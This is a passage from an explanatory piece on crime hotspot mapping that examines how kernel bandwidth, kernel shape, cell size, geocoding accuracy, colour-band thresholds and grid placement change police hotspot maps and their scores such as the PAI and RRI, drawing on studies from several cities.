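where f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the density at crime i, calculated without crime i. The surface here is a probability density with a total volume of one, so a bandwidth can't score well by raising the density everywhere. Removing the crime is essential. If it stayed in, the best bandwidth would be zero, because every crime would sit on top of its own infinitely tall spike.

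A bandwidth that is too narrow scores badly because the removed crimes fall into gaps between the mounds. One that is too wide also scores badly because it spreads the density over streets without crime and leaves too little where the crimes are. In theory, the bandwidth with the best score comes close to minimising the Kullback–Leibler loss, a standard measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one.

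For the nine crimes in the two-place town and a quartic kernel, the score is highest at about 230 metres. Place A is then the top hotspot, by 55 to 36. That looks like an objective answer, but it is fragile. Suppose there is a tenth crime, 600 metres from its nearest neighbour. Any bandwidth below 600 metres gives it a density of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the procedure has to choose a bandwidth above 600 metres. B becomes the top hotspot because of a crime that happened at neither place. (With a normal kernel, an isolated crime carries a heavy penalty instead of an infinite one.)

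Repeated coordinates have the opposite effect and favour a smaller bandwidth. If every crime in the file shares its exact position with another, the score keeps rising as the bandwidth shrinks towards zero. This can be true of nearly every crime in public data that place each offence at the centre of its postcode.

The score also gives all parts of the map equal weight, so a burglary on a quiet edge of town counts as much as one in the busiest street. But a force that patrols only the top few hotspots does not need an accurate density estimate for the edge of town.

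#### Burglary in Baton Rouge

Hu and colleagues used cross-validation on residential burglaries from 2011 in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Of the 3,575 burglaries they could place on the map, they used the 2,926 from January to October to choose the bandwidths and the 649 from November and December to test forecasts.

Their version of KDE spreads each burglary over time as well as space, so that last week's burglary counts for more than last month's. It has separate bandwidths for the east–west direction, the north–south direction and time, which the team set by cross-validation at 360 metres, 702 metres and 22 days. An ordinary circular mound would have had the same bandwidth in both directions. The team set the cell size at 100 metres to balance detail against computing time, and noted that an earlier study had used 250 metres.

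The team then ran a significance test to remove hotspots that could have arisen by chance. They placed simulated burglaries at random times and places on the city's residential land, mapped their density, and did this 1,000 times. A cell counted as significant if its real density was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. In Baton Rouge, significant hotspots covered up to about 25 per cent of the area with either form of KDE, but only up to about 11.5 per cent with ProMap, an older method that gives much more weight to the nearest and most recent crimes. Forecasters often mark the top 20 per cent of cells, which with ProMap would have included many cells that failed the test.

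The test is not especially hard to pass. It compares the real pattern with one in which burglaries are spread at random across residential land, so a street of apartment blocks can pass just because it has more homes to burgle than a street of detached houses. It also tests each cell separately, so about one in twenty would pass even if burglaries were random.

#### Violence in Lithuania

*Exploration-Based Statistical Learning for Selecting Kernel Density Estimates of Spatial Point Patterns* (Govorov, Beconytė and Gienko, 2025) tested many methods for choosing a bandwidth on 108,670 violent incidents that the Lithuanian police recorded in 2022. Each method is optimal by its own criterion. Excluding a few methods that gave implausible results, the bandwidths ranged from roughly 100 metres to nearly 12 kilometres.

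Cross-validation tended to give narrow bandwidths, usually under a kilometre, which undersmooth. Plug-in selectors, which use estimates to fill in the unknown parts of a formula for the total error, mostly gave bandwidths of around 10 kilometres and oversmoothed. Simple rules of thumb like Silverman's are also plug-in selectors. They assume the data form a single cloud, but violence in Lithuania is concentrated in several cities of different sizes.

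The same method gave different bandwidths in different software packages. Least-squares cross-validation gave 222 metres in one package and 6,182 metres in another. Likelihood cross-validation, a related method, gave 333 metres in one and 530 metres in another. A reader therefore couldn't reproduce the map from a police report that said only "we chose the bandwidth by cross-validation".

Govorov and colleagues recommend comparing the errors of several candidate surfaces instead of relying on any one selector. Their main check is the residual, which is the number of recorded crimes in an area minus the number the density surface estimates for it. A map of the residuals shows where the surface fits badly. They also used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the crimes into ten groups, draws the surface from nine and tests it on the tenth. They suggest using the total residual for a dataset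 as large as theirs, and leaving out one crime at a time for a small one.

When the team corrected for the country's borders, the total residuals were smallest at bandwidths of 2 to 3 kilometres and 11 to 13 kilometres. The team rejected the larger range as oversmoothed and chose about 2.8 kilometres, with a kernel stretched from north-west to south-east to follow the general direction of the data. Adaptive bandwidths, which narrow where crime is dense, left larger total residuals than fixed ones.

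But the total residual is a weak guide on its own. A surface can put too many crimes in one city and too few in another and still have the right total. One form of border correction forces the total to be right, and the paper acknowledges that the residuals then don't help show which surface is better. The researchers chose between 2,800 metres and 11 kilometres using their own judgement of what a sensible map looks like.

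That judgement suited a national map. The tests used normal kernels, so an ArcGIS user would need a search radius of nearly 8 kilometres to get the same smoothing, and most towns would then appear as a single hotspot. A patrol planner could follow the Lithuanian procedure but would need a smaller radius.

### Scoring maps against later crimes

Analysts can test a hotspot map by picking a past date, drawing the map from crimes before it and counting the crimes after it that fall inside the hotspots. Chainey and colleagues did this for the London boroughs of Camden and Islington. They chose 1 January 2003 because it gave them a full year of data on each side. Because New Year is an unusual time, they repeated the test for 13 March, an ordinary Thursday in term time. Kernel density estimation (KDE) forecast crime better than the other common mapping techniques, and street crime was easier to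 forecast than burglary or vehicle crime.

Three scores are common in this kind of test:

- Hit rate = n/N, where n is the number of later crimes inside the marked areas and N is the number in the whole study area.
- Predictive accuracy index (PAI) = (n/N) / (a/A), where a is the area marked and A is the whole study area.
- Recapture rate index (RRI) = (n/n₀) / (N/N₀), where n₀ and N₀ are the corresponding numbers of crimes in the earlier period.

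Chainey and colleagues introduced the PAI, and Ned Levine proposed the RRI in a response to their paper the same year. The scores can disagree about which map is better. Suppose a city of 100 square kilometres had 1,250 crimes last year and 1,000 this year, and an analyst draws two maps from last year's data:

| | Small map | Large map |
|---|---|---|
| Area marked | 1 km² | 10 km² |
| Last year's crimes inside | 100 | 400 |
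| This year's crimes inside | 50 | 300 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 30% |
| PAI | 5 | 3 |
| RRI | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The large map catches six times as many crimes, so it has the higher hit rate. But adding ground to a map never lowers its hit rate, and a map that marked the whole city would score 100 per cent. The PAI corrects for this by dividing the density of crime inside the hotspots by the density in the city as a whole. A score of 5 means that a marked square kilometre had, on average, five times as much crime as a typical square kilometre of the city.

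The correction creates the opposite incentive, to mark less area. A sensible map starts with the cells where crime is densest, so each further cell usually lowers the average density. The 9 square kilometres that only the large map marks had 250 crimes, or 28 per square kilometre, nearly three times the city's average. A force with enough officers would probably want to patrol there, but including this area cuts the PAI from 5 to 3. An analyst who wanted the highest possible PAI could mark a single cell 100 metres wide. If three crimes happened in it, the map would have a PAI of 30 but miss the other 997 crimes.

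*Considerations for developing predictive models of crime and new methods* (Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. A model that finds only a city's worst hotspot, with 10 per cent of the crime, gets a PAI of 10, while one that finds the three worst, which together have 27 per cent, gets 9.

The PAI also depends on the boundary of the study area. If the analyst of the 100-square-kilometre city added another 100 square kilometres of crime-free countryside, both maps' scores would double. This makes it risky to compare PAIs from different cities, although the ranking of maps within one study stays the same.

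The RRI measures stability by dividing the hotspots' share of crime this year by their share last year. The small map scores 0.63 because its share fell from 8 to 5 per cent. A low RRI can be a sign of undersmoothing, since hotspots that appear because of a chance run of crimes tend to fade. But the RRI does not measure whether the map found places with a lot of crime. Marking streets at random would give an RRI of about 1 on average, which is better than either map in the table.

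All three scores are easiest to interpret when the police have not yet acted on the map. If patrols prevent crimes in the marked areas, the scores fall, so a map that helped the police looks like a poor forecast.

#### The PAI at different thresholds

Hu and colleagues made eight weekly burglary forecasts for Baton Rouge, each based on the preceding month's burglaries. In the first week, 14 of the 84 burglaries fell within the 2 per cent of the area marked on their space-time map, compared with 11 each for ordinary KDE and ProMap. The difference of three burglaries raised the PAI from 6.5 to 8.3. Over the eight weeks, the space-time map's advantage was statistically significant.

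A single threshold could favour one method by chance, so the team calculated the PAI at steps of 0.1 per cent of the area, up to 25 per cent, and plotted it as a curve. The space-time map did best up to about 5 per cent of the area, after which its lead became less clear. The PAI peaked at about 2 per cent for all three methods. The curve is an improvement on reporting one number because it shows how much a method's lead depends on the threshold. However, the team chose 2 per cent for its detailed comparison after seeing that its own method did best there.

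The experiment is better evidence for including time than for choosing bandwidths by cross-validation. Cross-validation picked two distances for the space-time map, 702 metres and 360 metres. Ordinary KDE used the larger distance and did slightly worse with the smaller one. The team did not run the space-time map with a rule-of-thumb bandwidth, so it remains unclear how much cross-validation helped.

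#### Using scores to choose settings

An analyst can draw maps with many combinations of settings and keep the one with the highest score. The National Institute of Justice encouraged something close to this in 2017, when it ran a forecasting contest with the PAI as one of its scores. However, the winning settings may have scored highest by luck. If crimes are independent random events, a count of 50 has a standard error of about 7, so the small map's PAI of 5 is uncertain by about 0.7 either way. For the single cell with three crimes, the PAI of 30 is uncertain by 17. Tiny hotspots have the noisiest scores, so they have the best chance of scoring highest when an analyst tries fifty combinations. A fair test of the winning settings needs crimes from a further period that wasn't used to choose them.

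Joshi and colleagues advise analysts to justify settings such as bandwidth and cell size on theoretical or empirical grounds, and to check how much the forecasts change when those settings change. They also recommend testing over several periods and reporting both the average accuracy and how much it varies.

A proposed penalised version of the PAI, (n/N) / (a/A)^α, reduces its preference for small areas. The user sets α between 0, which gives the hit rate, and 1, which gives the PAI. Of the two maps in the table, the small one scores higher only if α is above 0.78. The formula makes the trade-off explicit but adds another setting for the analyst to choose.

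One way to choose α is to start from the area that the force can patrol, say 2 per cent of the city, and find the α that makes the score peak there. A simpler method is to mark the top 2 per cent on each candidate map and count the crimes inside. When every map marks the same area, the hit rate and the PAI always rank the maps in the same order.

Analysts still have to decide which errors matter most. A missed stabbing lowers the hit rate as much as a missed bicycle theft, unless the analyst scores them separately or weights them differently. The scores also don't distinguish between a hotspot where a patrol spent a quiet hour and one where officers stopped and searched a dozen people who had done nothing wrong.

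Joshi and colleagues suggest assigning a value to each outcome and choosing the model with the highest expected total. In their illustration, a correct forecast scores 1, a crime in an unmarked cell scores −1, and a marked cell without crime scores −0.5. The second of two hypothetical models scores higher on these values, but the first scores higher when they instead combine the hit rate, weighted 0.7, with the share of marked cells that had a crime, weighted 0.3. They accept that such values are subjective and argue that analysts should state them openly. Their penalty for a false alarm covers the police resources spent. A resident whom officers repeatedly stop might want a larger penalty, while someone whose unmarked street has had several recent burglaries might accept more false alarms.

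## How much do the marked areas change when the settings change?

Changing the settings of a hotspot map can change how much ground the hotspots cover, which streets they lie on, and how well the map scores against later crime. These effects are easy to confuse because researchers mostly report the score, which can change when either the size or the location of the hotspots changes.

Raising the threshold shrinks or removes hotspots but does not mark any new areas, because the density surface stays the same and only its densest parts remain marked. In the town with three crimes at one address (Place A) and six around a park (Place B), a quartic kernel with a bandwidth of 200 metres gives peak densities of 72 crimes per square kilometre at A and 36 at B. A threshold of 30 marks both places, and a threshold of 40 marks only A. Changing the bandwidth or the kernel changes the density surface,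 so it can also mark streets that were not marked before.

### Cell size and bandwidth in Newcastle

Spencer Chainey, a criminologist who helped introduce the predictive accuracy index (PAI) in 2008, later used it to test two settings, in an article in *Crime mapping & modelling* (Trotta, Kasprzyk and Donnay, 2013). He used police records of 1,304 residential burglaries and 1,838 assaults with injury from the year beginning October 2009 in Newcastle upon Tyne, a city of 292,000 people in north-east England.

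Chainey tested eight cell sizes, from 30 to 240 metres in steps of 30, with the bandwidth fixed at 450 metres. Chainey also tested eight bandwidths, from 100 to 800 metres in steps of 100, with the cell size fixed at 90 metres. For each of these 16 settings, Chainey mapped crime from the last one to six months before 1 April 2010 and tested the maps against crime in the first one to six months after it. These 36 combinations of periods, repeated for two types of crime, gave 1,152 tests.

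Cell size made little difference. The average PAI stayed between 6.6 and 7.1 for burglary and between 59.9 and 68.5 for assault, with the smallest cells scoring slightly better. Bandwidth had a much larger effect:

| Bandwidth | Average PAI, burglary | Average PAI, assault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 13.1 | 142.8 |
| 200 m | 11.1 | 91.7 |
| 300 m | 8.7 | 79.4 |
| 400 m | 7.1 | 68.3 |
| 500 m | 6.5 | 60.2 |
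| 600 m | 5.9 | 54.3 |
| 700 m | 5.6 | 48.6 |
| 800 m | 5.7 | 42.9 |

The table seems to show that a wide bandwidth sends officers to the wrong streets. But a wider bandwidth can also put more ground above the threshold, and marking more ground usually lowers the PAI even if the hotspots stay centred on the same streets. Chainey therefore ran a further check in which every map marked exactly 1 per cent of the city. These maps used crimes from January to March to forecast those from April to June:

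| Map | Burglaries inside, of 329 | Assaults inside, of 459 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell size 30 m | 29 | 158 |
| Cell size 240 m | 28 | 153 |
| Bandwidth 100 m | 35 | 166 |
| Bandwidth 800 m | 22 | 137 |

With the size of the marked area fixed, the narrow bandwidth's advantage shrinks from more than 3:1 to about 1.2:1 for assault, and from 2.3:1 to 1.6:1 for burglary. Hotspot size therefore probably explains most of the drop in the assault scores and much of the drop in the burglary scores. The assault conclusion is less certain because the maps behind the averages marked less than 1 per cent of the city, and two maps can differ more in their few hottest cells than in their top 1 per cent.

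The check also gives a minimum for how much the marked areas differed. The 100-metre map contained 13 more burglaries than the 800-metre map on the same amount of ground, so at least 13 burglaries, over a third of the 100-metre map's total, happened in places that only that map marked. For assault, the minimum is 29, about a sixth of the map's total. The real differences could be larger, because two maps can contain the same number of crimes in entirely different places, and Chainey did not measure how much the marked areas overlapped.

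Assaults in Newcastle cluster around the pubs and clubs of the compact city centre, so a map with almost any bandwidth will mark the centre as high risk. Burglaries form many smaller clusters across the residential districts. No cluster is much denser than the others, so a modest change in bandwidth can change which ones rank highest. The choice of bandwidth therefore matters more when a force maps burglary.

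The finding on cell size holds only if the bandwidth is larger than the cells. Chainey varied cell size only at a bandwidth of 450 metres, where the density each crime adds to the map changes little across a 240-metre cell. With a bandwidth of 100 metres, if the software calculates density only at cell centres, a crime more than 100 metres from the nearest centre adds nothing to the map. About 45 per cent of the ground on a 240-metre grid is that far from a centre, so the map could leave out nearly half the crimes.

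Chainey suggests drawing two maps: one with a 300-metre bandwidth to find the main problem area, and a second of that area with a 100-metre bandwidth and 10-metre cells. Although the narrowest bandwidth scores best, a 100-metre map of a whole city shows many small, scattered spikes, and police managers often reject such maps when they want a few areas to concentrate on. Chainey acknowledges that the first map may smooth away a small, intense hotspot elsewhere in the city, so that nobody draws a second map of it.

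### Crimes in the wrong place

A narrow bandwidth helps only if the crimes are mapped in the right place. In Newcastle, Chainey checked the records and found more than 95 per cent of them accurate to the street address. American records can be much less accurate. In *Effects of Data Quality on Predictive Hotspot Mapping*, Hart and Zandbergen (2012) studied about 400,000 crimes from 2007 and 2008, using data from the San Diego County sheriff and from police in Albuquerque, Arlington in Texas, Charlotte-Mecklenburg, Las Vegas and Tampa.

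Most geocoding software works from a file of street segments, each with a range of house numbers. If a block runs from 100 to 198, the software puts number 150 about halfway along, wherever the building really stands. A more accurate method uses a file that gives the position of every addressable building or, failing that, the centre of every plot of land. Hart and Zandbergen located 193,875 crimes both ways. The median distance between the two locations was 60 metres with the best street file and 81 metres with the worst. With one commercial street file, one crime in twenty was more than 244 metres out, and with another, more than 412 metres. The true errors are probably larger, because the vaguest addresses could not be matched and so were not measured.

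A 60-metre error in a crime's location can matter a lot or very little to a hotspot map, depending on the bandwidth. With a quartic kernel and a bandwidth of 50 metres, a crime that the software places 60 metres away adds nothing to the density at the spot where it happened. With a bandwidth of 100 metres, it adds 41 per cent of what it would add there if placed correctly, and with a bandwidth of 500 metres, it adds 97 per cent.

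The hit rates for assault in San Diego County follow the same pattern. With a bandwidth of 100 metres, Hart and Zandbergen got a hit rate of 13 per cent from building locations and 3 per cent from the local street file. At 500 metres the two hit rates were almost identical, at 33.1 and 33.5 per cent. An earlier study by Yutaka Harada and Takahito Shimada had found that hotspots changed little with the precision of the geocoding, but Hart and Zandbergen point out that it used a bandwidth of 500 metres.

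Some crimes are missing from the map because the software can't match their recorded locations to a street file. About 9 per cent of the American records gave only a junction or a block, not a full address. The local street file matched 71 per cent of these records in Albuquerque but none in Arlington. A junction with frequent robberies could therefore be a hotspot in one city and blank in the other because of how the software handles addresses. The choice of street file is a setting too, as is the score at which the software accepts a match.

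#### High scores from very small hotspots

Hart and Zandbergen also tested combinations of bandwidth and threshold. They mapped seven types of crime in Charlotte-Mecklenburg from 2007 records, using ten bandwidths from 50 to 500 metres and five thresholds of up to five times the average density. They then checked the maps against crimes from 2008.

At a bandwidth of 50 metres, raising the threshold from the average density to five times the average increased the PAI from 61 to 358 for assault and from 29 to 153 for burglary. The surface was the same, so the change came entirely from marking less ground. A PAI of 358 means that the hotspots covered at most 0.28 per cent of the area, even if they contained every assault in 2008, and the hit rate falls as the threshold rises. For most crimes, the threshold affected the PAI much less once the bandwidth reached 150 to 200 metres.

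Street geocoding typically puts crimes 60 metres or more from where they happened. A 50-metre map still scores well, probably because the errors repeat. If the software put a bar at the wrong end of its block in 2007, it would put it there again in 2008. Later assaults at the bar would then fall inside the hotspot and raise the score, but an officer who went to the hotspot might be at the wrong end of the block. Researchers can't detect this problem if they test the map with records geocoded the same way.

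The recapture rate index (RRI), which compares the hotspots' share of crime in the two periods, barely changed with the threshold and rose only gradually with the bandwidth. An analyst who relied on it would have concluded that these settings hardly matter.

### Does the kernel matter more than the bandwidth?

In *Kernel density estimation and hotspot mapping*, Hart and Zandbergen (2014) compared kernels, cell sizes and bandwidths for aggravated assault, robbery, commercial burglary and vehicle theft. Like Chainey, they found that cell size has little or no effect on predictive accuracy. But they concluded that the kernel has a considerable effect and the bandwidth only some effect.

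This is nearly the opposite of what most researchers believe, according to Govorov and colleagues. The Newcastle tests can't show which view is right, because they compared bandwidths and cell sizes but not kernels.

The disagreement may arise from different meanings of "the same bandwidth". When both bandwidths are set to the same number of metres, a normal kernel spreads each crime almost three times as far as a quartic one, so a researcher who switches kernels without adjusting the bandwidth also changes the amount of smoothing. Marron and Nolan (1988) showed in *Canonical kernels for density estimation* that only one way of rescaling kernels fully separates the choice of kernel from the choice of scale.

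As a rough estimate from the Newcastle figures, changing only the kernel could considerably lower the prediction accuracy index (PAI). If those maps used a quartic kernel, which Chainey describes as a common choice, switching to a normal kernel with a bandwidth of 200 metres would smooth them about as much as widening the quartic kernel to 566 metres. Interpolating between the rows of the table, that would cut the PAI from 92 to about 56 for assault and from 11 to about 6 for burglary.

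The kernels that did best in the 2014 article fit this explanation because, of the four tested, they smooth least at a given bandwidth. *The Influence of Data Classification Methods on Predictive Accuracy* (Milic, Popovic and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hart and Zandbergen compared normal, quartic, triangular and uniform kernels and recommended the quartic or the triangular.

*Association of violence with urban points of interest* (2020), which used the density of places such as shops and bars to model violence, compared six kernels and got a different result. The exponential kernel, whose weight falls steeply at first and then trails off over a long distance, did best. At the study's standard bandwidth of 75 metres, an exponential kernel has a standard deviation of about 130 metres in each direction, against 29 metres for a triangular one, so the best results came from the kernel that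 smooths most. Smoothing the locations of bars may call for a wider spread than smoothing the locations of crimes. Both studies' results make sense if the researchers were in effect comparing bandwidths.

Researchers could test this by giving every kernel the same standard deviation, or by applying Marron and Nolan's rescaling, and then comparing the scores again. If the quartic kernel still scored clearly higher, its shape would explain the advantage. The 2014 result is good evidence that analysts should not swap kernels casually, but until someone runs this test on crime data, it is weak evidence that one shape forecasts crime better than another.

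### How colour bands become hotspots

The top colour band on a crime map often becomes the hotspot, so the classification method often sets the threshold. Crime maps usually have four to six bands. With five, the common methods work like this:

| Classification method | Where the top band starts |
|---|---|
| Equal interval | Four-fifths of the way from the lowest density to the highest |
| Quantile | At the density that one-fifth of the cells exceed |
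| Natural breaks | At a gap in the values, placed so that densities within each band are as alike as possible |
| Standard deviation | At a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean |
| Multiples of the mean | At, say, three or five times the average density of all cells above zero |

Equal intervals and quantiles give different maps because crime densities are spread unevenly, with most cells at or near zero and a few very high. The equal interval method marks only the cells with densities close to the maximum, so a single address with many crimes can raise the threshold for the whole city. The quantile method marks the top fifth of cells however low their densities are, so in a quiet town some of the marked cells may have had very little crime.

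Published studies have used all of these methods. Milic and colleagues list three examples. An analysis of robbery in Roanoke, Virginia, used equal intervals, one of Houston marked everything more than three standard deviations above the mean, and one of Rochester, New York, used natural breaks. Chainey and colleagues used quantiles in their 2008 comparison of mapping methods in London. Scores from these studies would be hard to compare even if the cities and crimes were alike, because each method marks a different amount of ground.

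The name of a method doesn't guarantee the result either. In the Newcastle study, Chainey used five bands and the quantile method in MapInfo, a mapping package. If the top band had covered a fifth of the city, the PAI could not have exceeded 5, even if every crime had fallen inside it. The average scores for assault ranged from 43 to 143. Even the lowest requires hotspots that cover less than 2.5 per cent of the city, so MapInfo's default bands can't have covered equal areas.

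#### Three times the mean

Chainey and two colleagues proposed the multiples-of-the-mean method in 2002, with hotspots starting at three times the mean. With a quartic kernel, this threshold ensures that one isolated crime can never make a hotspot, whatever the bandwidth. A single crime's mound peaks at 3/(πh²), where h is the bandwidth, and its average height over the circle it covers is 1/(πh²), so the peak is exactly three times the average. If no mounds on the map overlap, every crime's peak just reaches the threshold and none exceeds it. If some overlap, the average rises and an isolated crime's peak falls below the threshold.

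This protection depends on the kernel. The triangular kernel has the same ratio of peak to average, so it gives the same result. A uniform kernel produces a flat mound, so a place needs more than three crimes within one bandwidth to pass the threshold. A normal kernel never reaches zero, so every cell in the city counts towards the average, including those far from any crime. In a city of 100 square kilometres with 500 crimes, the average density is 5 crimes per square kilometre and the threshold is 15. With a normal kernel and a bandwidth of 100 metres, a lone crime peaks at about 16, so it is marked as a hotspot. This is another way that changing the kernel can change the size of the hotspots.

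### Twenty maps of one part of Belgrade

Milic and colleagues tested how much the classification method matters. They mapped 140 robberies that happened between 2008 and 2010 in the urban part of Čukarica, a municipality of Belgrade. The area covers 8 square kilometres. They used a quartic kernel and 20-metre cells throughout, and took their bandwidths from four rules that software or other researchers recommend:

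- ArcGIS's old default gave 165 metres.
- The average distance from each robbery to its eighth-nearest neighbour gave 272 metres.
- The shortest distance at which clustering peaked gave 350 metres. (It peaked more strongly at 575 metres, but the team judged that too wide for such a small area.)
- ArcGIS's current default gave 429 metres.

The first of these figures may be wrong. The old default bandwidth was the shorter side of the map divided by 30. Milic and colleagues give the shorter side of the study area as 1,974 metres, which would make the default 66 metres. They may have measured a different rectangle or made a mistake. If 66 metres is right, the range of defensible bandwidths is wider than the one they tested.

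Five thresholds were applied to each of four bandwidths, producing 20 maps. Three of the thresholds were the top bands of ArcGIS's equal interval, quantile and natural breaks methods, and the other two were multiples of the mean. The maps were then tested against robberies from 2011, 2012 and 2013. The average hit rate ranged from 7 to 63 per cent and the average prediction accuracy index (PAI) from 2.3 to 41, although every map was made from the same 140 robberies.

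The published scores are enough to work out how much ground each map marked. Dividing a map's hit rate by its PAI gives the marked share of the area. The yearly hit rates also reveal the number of robberies in the test, because they are fractions of 29 in the first year and of 16 in each of the other two. That makes 61 robberies in all. In this table, each entry gives the share of the area marked, followed by the number of those robberies inside:

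| Threshold | 165 m | 272 m | 350 m | 429 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal interval | 0.2%, 4 | 0.5%, 6 | 1.0%, 6 | 2.1%, 12 |
| Five times the mean | 0.9%, 8 | 0.9%, 6 | 0.7%, 6 | 1.9%, 11 |
| Natural breaks | 1.0%, 8 | 1.7%, 12 | 4.5%, 16 | 6.9%, 26 |
| Three times the mean | 3.4%, 20 | 4.9%, 21 | 6.4%, 25 | 7.3%, 28 |
| Quantile | 8.6%, 33 | 15.6%, 39 | 20.4%, 35 | 24.7%, 35 |

The smallest hotspots cover about 1.4 hectares (36 of the 20-metre cells), and the largest cover 2 square kilometres, nearly 140 times as much. Depending on the map used, officers would go to a couple of buildings or a quarter of the district.

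In this test, the threshold affected the size of the marked area more than the bandwidth did. At a bandwidth of 165 metres, switching from equal intervals to quantiles multiplies the marked area by almost 50. Even at 429 metres, where the choice of threshold matters least, the largest marked area is 13 times the smallest. Changing the bandwidth while keeping the same classification method multiplies the area by at most 12, and by only about two if the threshold is three times the mean. An analyst's time is therefore probably better spent choosing the threshold than refining the bandwidth and accepting the default colour bands.

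#### The best score rests on four robberies

The map with the smallest marked area, made with equal intervals and the 165-metre bandwidth, has the highest PAI, 41. Its hotspots contained one robbery in 2011, two in 2012 and one in 2013, which gave yearly PAIs of 19, 69 and 35. One more robbery in 2012 would have added another 35 to that year's PAI.

Across the three years, the smallest map contained 4 of the 61 robberies in 0.18 per cent of the area, giving a PAI of 36. If robberies are independent random events, a count of 4 has a standard error of 2, so the PAI is uncertain by about 18 either way. The place was almost certainly a real hotspot, since a random patch of that size would have had about one chance in nine of containing even one robbery. But the PAI is too uncertain to show that this map is twice as good as the one with equal intervals and a 272-metre bandwidth, which contained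 six robberies and had a PAI of 21.

Each of the three scores is highest for a different map. The hit rate is highest for quantiles with the 272-metre bandwidth, the PAI for equal intervals with the 165-metre bandwidth, and the RRI for equal intervals with the 429-metre bandwidth. Averaged over the five thresholds, the RRI rises steadily with the bandwidth, from 0.56 at 165 metres to 0.88 at 429. The narrow hotspots lost more of their share of robbery in later years, as one would expect if some of them reflected chance runs of crime. The PAI mostly falls as the bandwidth increases, so an analyst could defend either a narrow or a wide bandwidth by choosing which score to report.

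#### Maps of similar size

Comparing maps that mark similar amounts of ground gives some idea of how much location matters. Five of the 20 maps, with bandwidths from 165 to 350 metres, mark between 0.7 and 1 per cent of the area, and each contains six to eight robberies. Three maps mark about 2 per cent and contain 11 or 12. Among small hotspots, the size of the marked area predicts the number of robberies inside quite well, and knowing the bandwidth adds little. With so few robberies, this comparison could easily miss a real difference.

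The larger maps differ more. With the quantile method, the 165-metre map marks 8.6 per cent of the area and contains 33 robberies, while the 429-metre map marks 24.7 per cent and contains 35. The 429-metre map therefore covers an extra 1.3 square kilometres but contains only two more robberies over three years. The 272-metre map marks much less ground than the 429-metre map but contains 39 robberies, so the wider bandwidth left out places where at least four robberies later happened.

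Milic and colleagues recommend three times the mean. They argue that the quantile method marks more area than police can handle, while equal intervals and five times the mean mark too little. The natural breaks method produces hotspots of a reasonable size, but it fits the bands to each dataset, which makes this year's map hard to compare with last year's. Officers can also understand "three times the average" without training in statistics.

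These are sensible reasons, and they don't depend on small differences in the scores. But the researchers used their own judgement to decide which hotspots were too large or too small, and a force with more officers might disagree. They tested one type of crime in one small area, and they call for larger datasets and longer periods. Their recommendation also doesn't specify a bandwidth. With a threshold of three times the mean, a force in Čukarica that switched from the 165-metre bandwidth to ArcGIS's current default would mark more than twice as much ground, and its hotspots would contain eight more robberies over three years.

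## Do grids, time windows and other forecasting methods raise the same problem?

A police force can avoid choosing a bandwidth by counting the crimes in each cell of a grid, or by using a forecasting model that estimates many of its values from past crime. Both methods still involve settings, because someone has to decide where to place the grid lines, and even a sophisticated model usually works on cells that someone chose.

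### Where the grid lines fall

The example town has three crimes at one address (Place A) and six around a park (Place B). Suppose the analyst counts crimes in squares 400 metres wide and marks any square with at least four as a hotspot. If the park is in the middle of a square, all six of B's crimes fall inside it, so B is a hotspot.

If the whole grid moves 200 metres east, which is half a cell, a grid line runs through the middle of the park with three crimes on each side, and the town has no hotspots. If the grid also moves 200 metres north, B's crimes fall into four squares, with no more than two in each. The square containing A then has the most crime, because no grid line can divide crimes at a single address.

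When crimes are counted by area, the result depends on how large the areas are and where their boundaries run. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. A regular grid makes the areas equal in size but does not remove the problem, which Chainey and colleagues rightly list as a weakness of grids too. Rickson, Hart and colleagues, however, write in *Are Measures of Patrollability affected by Tessellating Shape* that regular grids avoid the problem, and that other maps have it because they use census tracts or police districts.

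The position of the grid also limits how well any forecast can score. Mohler, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots*, give the example of four crimes on a grid of 16 squares, each in a different square. Even with perfect foresight, an analyst who can mark only two squares captures half of the crimes, for a predictive accuracy index (PAI) of 4. Two squares of the same size, placed without regard to the grid, can capture all four crimes, for a PAI of 8.

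Cell size can also be ambiguous. Safer Streets, a research project that is helping to develop a national hotspot map for England and Wales, describes its cells as 200-metre hexagons and needs about 1.5 million of them. That count is right only if each side is 200 metres long. An analyst who took 200 metres to be the width would draw hexagons with a third of the area, and so produce a very different map.

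### Cell size and shape

In *Identifying the appropriate spatial resolution for the analysis of crime patterns*, Malleson, Steenbeek and Andresen (2019) looked for suitable cell sizes in Vancouver by comparing crimes from 2015 and 2016. They reasoned that if little had changed in the city, a good cell size should give similar maps for both years. For each cell, they tested whether its share of the city's crime differed between the years by more than chance would explain. They scored each grid by the proportion of cells with no significant difference. They did this for 50 cell sizes and shifted each grid at random ten times so that the result would not depend on where the lines fell.

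For residential burglary, the score peaked when cells covered about 20 hectares (a square about 450 metres wide). With smaller cells, the maps increasingly reflected noise. For theft from vehicles, the score rose until cells shrank to about 20 hectares and then levelled off. Commercial burglary and bicycle theft cluster more tightly, and their scores were still rising slowly when cells had shrunk to 6 hectares (about 245 metres wide).

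These sizes are rough guides. A test is less likely to find a difference when a cell has few crimes, so small cells can look stable simply for lack of data. Malleson and colleagues left out cells with an expected count below five, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it. Residential burglary had also shifted somewhat between the two years, and without that shift its suitable cell size would have been smaller. The team doubts that any type of crime has a single right cell size, because the suitable size depends on how many crimes there are and how tightly they cluster.

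The Home Office's hexagons cover about 10 hectares each. In Vancouver, very few cells of that size had enough residential burglaries for a reliable comparison between years. A police force could still rank such cells by last year's burglaries, but many of the differences in rank would be due to chance.

The shape of the cells seems to matter less than their size. Rickson and colleagues compared squares and hexagons of equal area, about 3,700 square metres, using two years of assaults, burglaries and vehicle thefts in St. Petersburg, Florida. Hotspots made of hexagons were more compact, which should make them easier to patrol. Their median ratio of area to perimeter was 13 to 25 per cent higher, depending on the crime, partly because a hexagon's perimeter is 7 per cent shorter than that of a square of the same area.

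Cell shape made no significant difference to how stable the hotspots were. With either squares or hexagons, typically between a quarter and a third of all hotspot cells appeared on only one of two maps from successive 60-day periods. The study did not measure whether squares and hexagons marked the same streets.

### Counting crimes instead of smoothing them

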